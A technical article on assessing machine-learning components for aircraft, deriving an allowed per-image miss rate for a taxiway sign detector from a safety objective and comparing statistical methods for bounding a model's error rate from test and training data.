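The first line is the expected value as a weighted sum. Each image has only one right answer, so whether the model is wrong depends only on the image, and 1_f(x) can be moved outside the inner sum in the second line. Adding up Pr(x, y) over every possible answer leaves the probability of the image, which gives the third line. The fourth line is Pai's definition.

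The proof is short because the expected value of a variable that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. If statisticians can show that a model's generalisation error is below some limit, then its failure probability is below the same limit, which is a result safety engineers can use.

Pai proves the equality only for models that choose between two answers. A model that estimates distance from the runway centreline usually has a loss measured in squared metres, which is not a probability, so engineers would first have to decide how large an error counts as a failure, perhaps two metres. The zero-one loss also counts all mistakes equally, although missing a "no entry" sign may be far more dangerous than reporting one that does not exist. A safety assessment needs a separate probability for each failure mode, and EASA suggests using an error measure that reflects the hazard.

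### Whether models differ from other software

In Pai's formula, f could stand for any program, not just a machine-learning model. Specialists in software reliability have reasoned this way for over forty years, according to Ladkin's 2017 chapter *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*. In the urn model, each ball represents an input, with more balls for more common inputs, and the balls for inputs on which the program fails are marked. Running the program on the next input is like drawing a ball at random, and the probability of drawing a marked ball is the failure probability.

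Pai nevertheless treats the two kinds of software differently. The fault tree for his taxiway warning system gives the sign detector a failure probability. It leaves out logic errors in the conventional programs that use the detector's output, as recommended practice requires. Pai acknowledges that including the detector departs from that practice, which allows only hardware failures as basic events. He argues that fault trees can be calculated with any failure probability, and that he uses this one to set requirements, not to show that the system meets them. This justifies including the detector, but it does not explain why the other programs should be left out.

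Many trained models have no memory, which may be one reason they can have a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor object to software statistics mainly because a program's past can change its chance of failing next time. They concede that a constant probability of failure may be reasonable for software that stores nothing between runs, such as a simple logical interlock. Pai points out that a feed-forward network (one without internal loops) also stores nothing, so its answer depends only on the current image.

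The exception applies more easily to the network than to the whole ML component. Pai's component stores its last twelve outputs and uses them to confirm a sign, and successive images of one sign are similar. If the network misses the sign in one image, it will probably miss it in the next, so the images are not independent trials.

According to Ladkin, a proper trial requires the engineer to specify the starting state, the input that begins the trial and what counts as success, and earlier trials must not affect later ones. His example is a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. British regulations require statistical evaluation of such systems. After each shutdown command, the device sets all its memory to zero before anyone reactivates it. For the sign detector, a comparable trial would be one complete approach to a sign, starting with no stored answers. But conventional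 software can meet these conditions too, so they do not distinguish it from trained models.

A stronger reason is that people know models make mistakes. In Rushby and colleagues' theory of certification, assessors can leave a level A program out of the fault tree because they believe it has a high p_nf, the probability that it has no relevant fault. A detector that missed 15 of 1,000 signs in its test has a p_nf of zero, so its safety depends entirely on how often it fails and how the rest of the system responds. Leaving it out of the fault tree would mean assuming a failure probability of zero, which the test contradicts.

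This argument would also apply to a conventional program with an unresolved problem that could affect safety. The useful distinction is therefore between software that assessors believe to be free of relevant faults and software they know will sometimes fail. Most conventional aircraft software is meant to be in the first group, while almost any model that interprets camera images is in the second. A model that reproduces a finite table could be in the first group, and need no failure probability, if engineers have checked every entry.

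A camera model's errors are also frequent enough to measure, unlike failures that occur at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A detector that misses 2% of signs will miss about 20 in a representative test of 1,000. Developers cannot simply fix each mistake as they find it, because retraining the model on a missed sign changes parameters that also affect its answers to other images.

The authorities may have few alternatives to statistics in any case. Ladkin (2024) observes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the usual verification techniques in industrial safety standards do not work on a "black box" whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Statistical evaluation could in theory fill the gap, but he notes that its use for safety-related software is still controversial. The committee is at least considering it, since Pai says parts of his work have informed its unfinished standard.

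### Automatic landing and satellite navigation

Aviation already uses probabilities for two functions that depend on fixed programs. The first is automatic landing. Given the same wind, aircraft weight and radio signals, an automatic landing system would put the aircraft down on the same spot every time. In practice these conditions vary, so the touchdown point does too. EASA's specifications for all-weather operations, CS-AWO, limit how often that point may be unsafe. On average, the aircraft may touch down less than 60 metres beyond the start of the runway in no more than one landing in a million. The limit is one in 100,000 when engineers hold one condition, such as the wind, at its worst permitted value and let the others vary.

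Engineers show compliance mainly by simulation. They draw winds, weights and signal errors from agreed statistical descriptions, simulate many landings, and check the simulator against far fewer real ones. To show by counting alone, with 99% confidence, that no more than one landing in a million is too short, they would need about 4.6 million simulated landings with none too short. Because the touchdown point changes fairly smoothly with the conditions, they can also fit a curve to the touchdown points from fewer landings and estimate the rare cases from its tail.

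In satellite navigation, the corresponding figure is integrity risk, the probability that the indicated position is wrong by more than a safe limit and the crew is not warned in time. Rife and colleagues observe that designers of the monitors that guard against this accept that even a well-designed system sometimes goes wrong, whereas developers of aviation software assume that verified software is perfect. One type of monitor, inside the aircraft's receiver, uses signals from more satellites than it needs to fix a position and checks whether they agree.

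A traditional calculation for this monitor assumes that one of the satellites in use sends a seriously wrong signal once in 10,000 hours, and that the monitor misses one such signal in a thousand. The integrity risk is then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The satellite fault rate is based on service history and covers wrong signals from any cause. The miss rate describes a fixed program working as designed, which misses a wrong signal when ordinary noise in the measurements hides the disagreement. Engineers can calculate or simulate how often this happens from the satellites' positions and the known size of the noise.

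The receiver's monitor is a close precedent for a sign detector. It is a deterministic program with a stated probability of missing what it is meant to detect, and engineers multiply by that probability when they calculate risk. In aviation practice, therefore, a program does not have to be random to have a failure probability.

However, neither precedent's figure includes programming faults, which developers of landing systems and receivers must deal with separately through development assurance. Engineers can also describe the inputs to these two functions with a fairly small number of measured quantities, such as wind speed or signal noise, and they know from physics and the program's design how the result depends on them. Nobody has a comparable description of every view a camera might have of an airport, or a theory that predicts which views a network will get wrong. A camera model's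 failure probability therefore has to come almost entirely from counting mistakes on test images.

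## Deriving a model's allowed error rate from an aircraft safety target

Before engineers count a model's mistakes, they need to know how many the aircraft can tolerate. The sign detector in earlier sections comes from a worked example of how to calculate this. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) covers a system that helps a taxiing aircraft stop before a "no entry" sign. In 2025, Pai revised that assessment and used it to derive how often the network may miss a sign in a single image. His method is research, not official guidance, and he knew of no earlier work that systematically linked system safety to model performance.

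### From the failure condition to a single sign

When the ML component confirms a sign, a braking controller can warn the crew or apply the brakes. Pai considers only the warning. The signs keep aircraft out of places such as one-way taxiways and roads that cross the airfield. Pilots are already supposed to spot them and slow down, so the system adds protection in case the crew is distracted. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore classified a lost or wrong warning as minor, which gives a safety objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

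The budget for a single sign follows in three steps:

1. The average flight lasts four hours, so 10⁻³ per hour is 4 × 10⁻³ per flight.
2. The fault tree gives a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to signs that the ML component fails to confirm.
3. The aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so the budget for each is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one miss in 5,000.

Pai states the last figure per flight or per taxi operation, but it is a probability per sign, because the calculation divides by the number of signs. The figure therefore depends on the airline's routes as well as on severity. With ten signs per flight, the allowed error probability for each sign would be only 4 × 10⁻⁵.

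The one-tenth share in step 2 is a design choice, because the safety objective does not specify how to divide the total among its causes. For hardware, engineers can use failure rates from service to guide the division. They have no such record for a new network, so they may have to revise the split once they see what error rate the network can achieve.

Pai also corrected the fault tree. The 2024 version treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. He points out that a warning can be missing while every device is working, simply because the network did not recognise the sign. He therefore puts it under malfunction, and keeps the old budgets so that readers can compare the results. Simplified, his tree looks like this:

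```
The warning malfunctions (minor, 10⁻³ per flight hour)
OR
 |-- The cockpit warning system shows the wrong indication
 |-- Other hardware breaks
 |-- The braking controller malfunctions
       OR
        |-- its own decision logic is faulty: no figure
        |-- the ML component malfunctions
              EITHER it confirms a sign that is not there
              OR it fails to confirm a sign that is there:
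                 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign
```

The last entry, which Pai calls insufficient performance, is unusual because the network gives a wrong answer even though nothing has broken and the program runs as its developers built it.

### Twelve images and six detections

Pai sets the threshold for confirming a sign at six detections, in any order, among the twelve images.

The figure of twelve images comes from the time available to detect a sign. The aircraft taxies at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the aircraft travels 46 metres before braking, then another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves 19 metres, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. At ten images a second, the detector can process twelve in that time.

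Write p for the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. The component fails to confirm the sign when the network misses it in seven or more images. If p is the same for every image and the misses are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images the network misses. There are 792 ways to choose seven. With p at 0.1, the terms are:

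| Images missed | Probability |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 9 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 to 12 | less than 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is a quarter of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ budget. Raising p to 0.124 brings it to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, which just meets the target. On these assumptions, a network that misses the sign in about one image out of eight is good enough for a component that must confirm 99.98% of signs. The improvement comes entirely from treating each image as an independent chance to detect the sign, but Pai concedes that successive images of the same sign are not independent.

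Pai turns the two values of p into separate requirements. The network's generalisation error must not exceed 0.124, and its measured miss rate in testing must not exceed 0.1. The difference allows the true error to be higher than the test result and determines how many test images the developers need.

He adds a limit on the share of missed images in a window, 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. This limit is harder to apply because it amounts to 2.2 images out of twelve. A window with three misses exceeds it, even though the component could miss three more and still confirm the sign. By the binomial formula, a network with p at exactly 0.1 would exceed the limit in about 11% of windows. The limit might work as a warning of declining performance, but developers could not enforce it on every window.

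### Why the 2024 answer was more lenient

Dmitriev and colleagues allowed the network to miss the sign in 19% of images and required only five detections out of twelve. The component therefore fails only when the network misses the sign in eight or more of the twelve images. With p = 0.19, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, twice the budget.

Most of the gap between 0.19 and 0.124 comes from the confirmation rule. If five detections are enough, p can reach about 0.172 under the binomial formula before the component exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁴. The rest of the gap, from 0.172 to 0.19, is a discrepancy in the calculation.

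Pai reports that the 2024 paper used a Poisson distribution with little justification, while acknowledging that a binomial would be more precise. A Poisson distribution approximates a binomial well when there are many trials and each has a small chance of the event. Here there are only twelve images, and almost one in five is missed, so the approximation is poor. But this alone does not explain why the old figure was too lenient, because a Poisson distribution applied to the number of misses in the usual way gives a failure probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻³ for p = 0.19, which is further from the target than the binomial result. The binomial result does match the 4 × 10⁻⁴ budget before it is divided between two signs. The 2024 paper may therefore have used the undivided budget, a factor-of-two error that even specialists can make in a simple example.

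### False alarms

The calculation covers only approaches where a sign is present, so the network can be right or miss the sign, but it can't make a false confirmation. The fault tree puts false confirmations under the same failure condition as missed signs, so the two must share its limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false confirmations makes his requirements too optimistic. He suggests future work using a multinomial model, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes.

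The omission could matter a great deal, because an aircraft spends far more time away from signs than near them. Suppose that the network wrongly reports a sign in 5% of images that contain none, and that these mistakes are also independent. A ten-minute taxi contains about 500 separate windows of 1.2 seconds. The same formula then gives:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest allowed miss probability per image | Taxi operations with a false warning |
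|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.172 | 1 in 11 |
| 6 | 0.124 | 1 in 180 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 1 in 4,000 |

Pai considers the same three rules and reads a slightly wider range of miss probabilities, 0.087 to 0.177, from a graph. The last column, which rests on the invented 5%, shows how often false warnings would occur, which he would have to weigh against the miss probabilities. With six detections, one false warning in 180 taxi operations is about 5.6 × 10⁻³, more than the 4 × 10⁻³ per flight that the objective allows for all causes. A network could therefore meet all his requirements and still make the system fail its objective. Requiring seven detections would solve that problem, but the network would then have to miss a third fewer signs.

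### Unequal mistakes and other simplifications

The formula counts every missed sign the same, whether the sign stands at an empty one-way taxiway or a road with traffic. The allowed error rate is an average over both, so a detector that does well on signs that are common and harmless to miss can stay within it even if most of its misses are dangerous. Engineers could set a separate rate for each kind of sign, but each rate would need its own test. Pai does not do this, though he plans to extend the method to models that distinguish several classes and to other measures of loss.

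He also excludes other sources of error by assuming that the camera works and stays in position, that nothing in view resembles a "no entry" sign, that no data arrive corrupted or out of order, and that the software that prepares the images adds nothing misleading. Some of these belong elsewhere in the fault tree, where conventional methods can deal with them. But the error rate of the network itself should account for similar objects, because its job is to tell a "no entry" sign from other red and white things.

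Pai also leaves out inputs that are slightly disturbed or abnormal. He proposes treating the 0.124 as a total that also covers these inputs, with one part for failures under disturbance and the rest for ordinary mistakes on new images. The limit on ordinary mistakes would then be lower than 0.124.

### Whether the network belongs in the fault tree

Pai defends his departure from hardware-only fault trees partly by saying that he uses the tree to specify requirements, not to verify them. He adds that the design has a single channel, with one camera and one network, so a failure anywhere in the chain disables all of it. This lack of redundancy makes the budgets stricter than those for other architectures. He argues that any error in the requirements should be on the cautious side.

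The point about specifying is sound during early design, when every number in the tree is a target, but it helps less at the end of the project. For the system safety assessment, engineers will have to enter a measured figure for the network or leave the entry blank, which would discard the budget that justified the network's requirements. If authorities accept the method for setting requirements, they will probably also have to decide what evidence can support the measured figure.

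The argument about caution is weaker. A single channel leads to a stricter budget for the component, but converting that budget to one for the image relaxes it from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.124. This conversion depends on the binomial model, whatever the architecture.

### Stricter safety targets

The severity grade depends on the system's role. TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics' *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* describes three versions of a related sign classifier, all of which could use the same network. The version that only announces signs to the pilot is level D. A version that also makes emergency stops, which the pilot can override, is level C, and one that supports fully autonomous ground operations is level A or B.

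Neither paper extends the calculation to these cases, but the formula makes it easy. The table below keeps everything else in the example the same, including the tenth share, the two signs per flight and the rule of six detections out of twelve:

| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Budget per sign | Highest miss probability per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.124 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.061 |
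| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.031 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.016 |

From top to bottom, the safety objective becomes a million times stricter, while the allowed miss probability p falls only to about an eighth. This is because a failure requires seven misses to coincide, so its probability shrinks roughly with the seventh power of p. Halving p makes a failure more than a hundred times less likely.

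The lower rows should not be taken as achievable targets, because they multiply probabilities as if each image were independent. The same assumption failed for Knight and Leveson's separately written programs. If the network's answers for one sign were all right or all wrong together, twelve images would give no more protection than one, and the limit in the last column would fall to the budget beside it. For a hazardous condition, the limit would drop from one missed image in 32 to one in 50 million. The true limit probably lies between the two. A single-channel design would in any case be unacceptable for a catastrophic condition, since no single failure may cause one.

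Detecting other aircraft leads to strict targets sooner. In work with EASA on Daedalean's camera-based traffic detector, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, graded what happens when the system gives wrong guidance:

| Situation | Severity |
|---|---|
| It advises a pilot, and the crew knows that it has failed | Minor |
| It advises a pilot, the crew does not know, and no other aircraft is a threat | Major |
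| It advises a pilot, the crew does not know, and another aircraft is a threat | Hazardous |
| It guides an autonomous aircraft, and nothing detects the error | Catastrophic |

Under this grading, even a traffic detector that only advises the pilot can contribute to a hazardous failure condition. That would normally require level B, which EASA's guidance excludes for now. An announced failure is graded only minor, which makes a self-check useful. Cima and colleagues also analysed the fault tree, but the public version of their report omits that analysis as confidential, so it gives the severities but not the error rates that follow from them.

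### Limits set by judgement

Dalla Corte (2026) sets limits differently in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters. The model he considers predicts how a helicopter's latitude and longitude will change over the next ten seconds of an approach. Because the outputs are numbers, he has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. He starts from the navigation accuracy required on approach, 0.3 nautical miles. Errors in latitude and longitude can combine, so he divides by √2 and rounds down to 0.2 nautical miles for each. His measure, the exceedance rate, is the share of test outputs with an error above this limit.

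Dalla Corte classes misleading guidance that the crew does not notice as a major failure condition. For that severity, the exceedance rate must stay below 5% minus a margin for generalisation, though it may reach 7.5% in the parts of the operational design domain where the model does worst. The general ceilings for the other severities are 10% for minor, 3% for hazardous and 1% for catastrophic. He chose these values as ambitious but achievable and did not derive them from the probabilities per flight hour, which he applies only to hardware. They happen to be close to the miss probabilities in the table for the sign detector, although the two models do different jobs.

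In his closing chapter he sketches how to connect the two kinds of number. If the model produces five outputs a second, it produces 18,000 an hour, and an exceedance rate of 5% means about 900 bad outputs. The major limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour would be hopeless if each of them were a failure. If only k bad outputs in a row are dangerous, his formula for the failure probability per flight hour is

(18,000 / k) × 0.05ᵏ

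which gives 2 × 10⁻⁶ for k = 7, comfortably within the limit. However, the formula divides the hour into separate blocks of seven outputs and misses runs that straddle two blocks. Counting runs that start anywhere gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, slightly over the limit, so the system would have to tolerate seven bad outputs in a row and fail only at the eighth.

Dalla Corte leaves this conversion out of his recommended process because he considers its assumptions strong. It treats successive errors as independent and relies on engineers to judge how many in a row are dangerous. He also questions whether targets written for hardware suit trained models, and suggests that regulators may need to set new ones.

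Paul and colleagues set no numerical limit on the network's error in their runway alignment study for the FAA, even though a failure of their system would be catastrophic. They require the network to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline, but don't specify how accurately.

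## Estimating a model's error rate from test data

Pai requires the sign-detecting network to have a generalisation error of at most 0.124. To check this, developers count the network's mistakes on a set of test images and use the count to calculate, with a stated confidence, an upper limit on its error rate for new images. Several methods exist for this calculation, and they need very different amounts of data, mainly because they make different assumptions about how the developers arrived at the model. All of them require independent examples from the conditions in which the network will be used, and these are hard to obtain in aviation.

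### A frozen model and an unused test set

In the simplest case, the developers freeze the model before anyone runs it on the test set. The model then has the same probability p of failing on each test example, and p is its generalisation error under the zero-one loss. The number of mistakes in n examples follows a binomial distribution. If the testers see k mistakes, the exact binomial limit p_U is the solution of

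Σ C(n, i) · p_Uⁱ · (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed from i = 0 to i = k

The left side is the chance that a model with error rate p_U would make k mistakes or fewer. A model with a higher error rate would be even less likely to make so few mistakes, so the testers can claim with confidence 1 − α that the true error rate is no higher than p_U. When k is zero, this is the rule for failure-free testing, which requires about 4.6/p examples at 99% confidence.

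The detector that missed 15 signs out of 1,000 has a measured miss rate of 1.5%. The exact upper limit on its true miss rate, at 99% confidence, is about 2.7%, so its developers could not claim that it misses no more than 2% of signs. They could make that claim from a test of 1,000 signs only if the detector missed at most nine. A detector whose true miss rate is 1.5% meets the requirement but has only about a 7% chance of missing nine or fewer. With about 4,200 signs, a measured rate of 1.5% would be enough to support the claim.

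The 99% describes the testing procedure. If many teams tested their models this way, at most one in a hundred would state a limit below its model's true error rate.

Pai uses a more general result, Hoeffding's inequality. Write R for the generalisation error and R̂ for the average loss on n examples. Then

Pr(|R − R̂| > ε) ≤ δ, where δ = 2e^(−2nε²)

and solving for the number of examples gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

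Here ε is the tolerance, the largest gap between R and R̂ that the engineers will accept, and δ limits the chance that a test produces a larger gap. The inequality works for any loss between 0 and 1. For example, engineers could use it for a position estimate by capping each error at five metres and dividing by five. To be this general, the formula has to cover the most variable case, a model that is wrong half the time, so its limit is looser than necessary for a model that is rarely wrong. For the detector that missed 15 signs, it gives a 99% limit of 6.6%, compared with 2.7% from the exact binomial method.

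Pai's limits of 0.124 on the true miss probability and 0.1 on the measured rate leave room for a tolerance of 0.024. He halves it to 0.012 as a safety margin and sets δ to 0.001:

n ≥ ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) = 26,392.02

The developers therefore need 26,393 independent images. Without the safety margin, they would need only about 6,600, because the margin halves the tolerance and this quadruples the number. Reducing δ has a much smaller effect, and making it a thousand times smaller would raise the number only to about 50,400.

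Pai chose a δ of 0.001 to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective. However, δ limits how often a test misleads the engineers, while the safety objective limits how often the warning malfunctions in use. The safety assessment does not determine δ, so the applicant and the authority would have to agree on it.

For a detector that is simply right or wrong on each image, the exact binomial method is much cheaper. The table below assumes a measured miss rate of exactly 0.1 and 99.9% confidence:

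| Method | Limit on the true miss probability | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, as Pai applies it | 0.112 | 26,393 |
| Hoeffding, upper limit only | 0.112 | 23,986 |
| Exact binomial | 0.112 | about 6,500 |
| Exact binomial, no safety margin | 0.124 | about 1,750 |

The first row requires slightly more images than the second because Pai's formula also accounts for tests that overestimate the network's error rate, which is not a safety risk.

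The difference between the methods grows as the limit becomes stricter, because the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/p for the binomial method, where p is the failure limit, and 1/ε² for Hoeffding's inequality, where ε is the tolerance. Suppose a project has to show with 99.9% confidence that a model fails on no more than one input in 100,000. The exact binomial method needs about 690,000 examples without a mistake, while Hoeffding's inequality with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ needs about 3.8 × 10¹⁰. At ten images a second, recording would take 19 hours for the first and 120 years for the second. Real collection would take far longer in both cases because successive images are not independent.

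The binomial test can allow some mistakes, at a cost:

| Mistakes allowed | Examples needed for a limit of 10⁻⁵ at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 690,000 |
| 1 | 920,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 million |
| 5 | 1.6 million |
| 10 | 2.4 million |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. If they move down a row each time they find a mistake, they give a bad model repeated chances to pass.

### Limits computed from the training data

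Labelled examples are expensive, and developers cannot train a model on the ones they hold back for testing. Researchers have therefore looked for limits on the error rate that are computable from the training data alone. Pai suggests that his formula can set the size of the training set as well as the test set. But Hoeffding's inequality, in the form he uses, holds only for a model chosen without reference to the examples, and training selects parameters for how well they do on those examples.

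The standard correction is the union bound. If training could have produced any of M different models, the chance that at least one of them has a misleading training error is at most M times the chance for a single model. The tolerance then becomes

ε = √[(ln M + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)]

A network with 1,000 parameters, each stored in eight bits, has at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ versions, so ln M is about 5,545. If its developers train it on ten million examples and keep δ at 0.001, its true error is at most 1.7 percentage points above its training error. For a network with 100,000 parameters and 60,000 training images, the same formula gives a tolerance of about 2.15. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is useless, or "vacuous" as researchers call it. Reducing the tolerance to Pai's 0.012 would take about 1.9 billion images.

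Counting versions does not work when parameters vary continuously. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the count with what is now the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. A straight line can divide three points on a page into two groups in all eight ways, provided that the points do not lie in a row. No four points allow this, so the VC dimension of straight lines is 3. For a family with VC dimension d, a common form of the bound is

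R ≤ R_train + √[(d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n]

where R_train is the training error. Even for a straight line fitted to 1,000 points, the square root is about 0.17 when δ is 0.01. The VC dimension of a deep network is often far larger than the number of training examples, which makes the bound vacuous.

These bounds are loose because they cover everything that training might produce from any data. A large network can memorise randomly labelled images, so that its training error is zero but it does no better than guessing on new images. A bound that depends only on the network's form, its training error and the number of examples must hold in this case too, so it can't be low for the same network trained on correct labels.

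PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") take account of the parameters that training actually found. Before using the data, the engineer chooses a distribution P over the possible parameters. After training, the engineer forms a second distribution, Q, around parameters that work well. One common form of the bound is

kl(R̂_Q, R_Q) ≤ [KL(Q, P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

R̂_Q and R_Q are the training error and the true error, averaged over networks drawn at random from Q. On the left, kl measures the difference between the two. On the right, KL measures how far training moved the distribution from P to Q. If Q is close to P, the bound can be tight even for a network with many parameters.

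Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks…*, used this method on networks with more parameters than training examples. One had about 471,000 parameters and learned from 55,000 images to sort handwritten digits into two groups. Its KL term was about 5,100, or about 0.094 per training image. With a training error of 2.8%, this limits the true error to 16.1%. When they trained the network on random labels, the calculated limit rose above 1, as it should. With the correct labels, however, the error on the 10,000 test images was only 3.4%, and an exact binomial limit from those images would have been below 4%.

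Later researchers narrowed the gap by using part of the training data to choose P and computing the bound on the rest. On standard collections of small images, the best of these bounds are within a few percentage points of the measured error. But the better P is, the more the method resembles an ordinary test on held-out data, and the two are nearly the same when P and Q are identical. The basic PAC-Bayes guarantee also covers a network that draws new parameters from Q for each input, whereas an aircraft would carry one fixed set. Extending the guarantee to that set takes further analysis and usually loosens the bound.

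EASA examined how useful generalisation bounds are in practice through the MLEAP project, which ran from May 2022 to May 2024. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project and updated a survey of bounds from the first CoDANN study. According to a presentation by EASA (2024), they selected 17 bounds and first evaluated them on networks that classify pictures of clothing, using 60,000 training images. Before training, the bounds were vacuous for networks with very many parameters. After training, they were tighter but still too high to give useful assurance for deep networks. Some bounds were tight for small networks with a lot of data.

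The partners then turned to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft skins, and reproducing the advisories of ACAS Xu. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report the same pattern, with precise bounds for moderately sized networks and inconclusive ones for deep networks. They also warn that, for some bounds based on the size of a network's weights, a network with a worse bound may generalise better.

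The ACAS Xu task suits these bounds because it uses 45 fairly small networks and has about 600 million possible inputs. But engineers can check a finite table entry by entry, as in a Safety Net, which makes a bound unnecessary. By contrast, the partners on the damage detector had only 28 training images, six validation images and three test images of lightning strikes. Even if a detector made no mistakes on three independent images, the exact binomial upper limit on its error rate would be 63% at 95% confidence. The first model scored 41% on lightning strikes and about 62% on dents, against a target of 95%.

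EASA's full project report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), concludes that bounds need support from other evidence, such as statistical comparisons, simulation under different conditions and an analysis that explains the remaining 5% or 1% of errors to experts. Objective LM-14 in EASA's guidance also requires applicants to check their anticipated bounds against the test set. For a deep network, the test set is currently the only practical source of a usable limit.

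### Margins for individual predictions

An error rate describes a model's answers as a group, but some systems need a margin around each answer. A steering system, for example, may need to know how far its position estimate could be from the truth. Conformal prediction, one of the project's suggested supplements, can provide such margins for any frozen model:

1. Engineers set aside n calibration examples with known right answers.
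2. They run the model on each example and record the size of its error.
3. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In use, the system reports each prediction plus or minus that error.

Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, and the engineers have 999 calibration examples and want 99% coverage. They take the 990th smallest error. If it is 1.8 metres, they add a margin of 1.8 metres to each side of every estimate. This works because, if the next example comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest. The argument requires no assumption about the network or the shape of its error distribution.

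However, the 99% is an average over all conditions of use. If the margin always holds by day but fails on one night landing in ten, and a tenth of landings are at night, the overall coverage is 99%. A crew landing at night faces ten times the stated risk that the margin will fail. Engineers can calibrate separately for night landings if they have enough examples, but they cannot do this for every combination of conditions.

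The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Their 999 examples could have been unusually easy. The binomial formula gives about a 7% chance that the true coverage is below 98.5%. To claim at least 99% coverage with 99% confidence, they would have to use the 997th smallest error instead of the 990th, which widens the margin.

Conformal prediction doesn't make the model more accurate. A poor position estimator gets wide margins, and a poor sign detector often outputs "sign or no sign", which doesn't help a pilot. According to EASA's project report, the method is insufficient by itself to assess generalisation.

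*Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) includes similar margins in a ten-step validation procedure that Airbus and the Polytechnic University of Madrid developed together. Its main example is a design tool for use on the ground. A neural network takes 26 inputs, such as the location of a fuselage section and the loads on it, and predicts six "reserve factors" from 0 to 5. Each factor corresponds to one way the structure could fail, and 0 means an extreme risk. Such a network could replace slower numerical simulations.

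On about a million test points, the predictions for one failure mode had an R² of 0.999 (1 is a perfect fit). But a few errors were far larger than a bell curve would predict, and some of them seriously underestimated the risk of failure. Lacasa and colleagues tried three standard error distributions and rejected them all, because two predicted too few extreme errors and the third far too many. Engineers can estimate rare touchdown points in automatic landing from the tail of a fitted curve, but here the choice of curve would have determined the estimate.

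The procedure also checks whether the test set is fair. Lacasa and colleagues divide the data into about 800 groups by category, such as position on the fuselage, and measure the distance from each test point to the nearest training point in its group. If a test point is much closer than training points usually are to each other, the test is too easy. If it is much farther away, the model has little nearby data to work from. They accept the training-test split if at least 95% of the test points are in the normal range.

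They then look for places where errors concentrate. The model's errors were similarly small for most stringers (the stiffeners that run along the fuselage), but varied much more for four of them. Errors also tended to be larger for high reserve factors, where they matter less because the structure is far from failing.

In the last step, they calculate margins from one set of data and check them on another. Margins meant to contain 95% of the true values did contain about 95%. To account for differences between conditions, they calculate separate margins for ranges of the predicted value and of each input, which gives each prediction 28 intervals. The overlap of all 28 is the least conservative choice, although they describe it as the most conservative. It is no wider than the narrowest interval, so it misses the true value at least as often as any of them. A cautious engineer would use the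 range that covers all 28. Even a correct 95% margin misses the true value for 50,000 predictions in a million, and the engineer still has to find out how large those errors are.

### Weighting local tests by the conditions of use

A random test set contains few examples of rare conditions, where a model may be at its worst. Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, test small regions of the input space separately and then weight the results. They divide the space into cells, each small enough that all the inputs in it should have the same right answer, and calculate

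failure probability = Σ (probability that an input falls in the cell) × (share of the cell that the model gets wrong)

The first factor comes from the operational profile, the software-reliability term for how often each kind of input occurs, which engineers estimate from operating data. To estimate the second factor, they take an example with a known answer, disturb it in many ways within the cell and count the wrong answers. This local robustness test measures only how fragile the model is near one example, so the result is weighted by the first factor to account for how much that fragility matters in use. The sum is the same as Pai's definition of failure probability, with cells in place of single inputs.

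An invented example with just two large groups of images shows the benefit:

| Conditions | Share of use | Wrong answers in tests | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 0.98 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| Low sun on wet tarmac | 0.02 | 30% | 0.006 |

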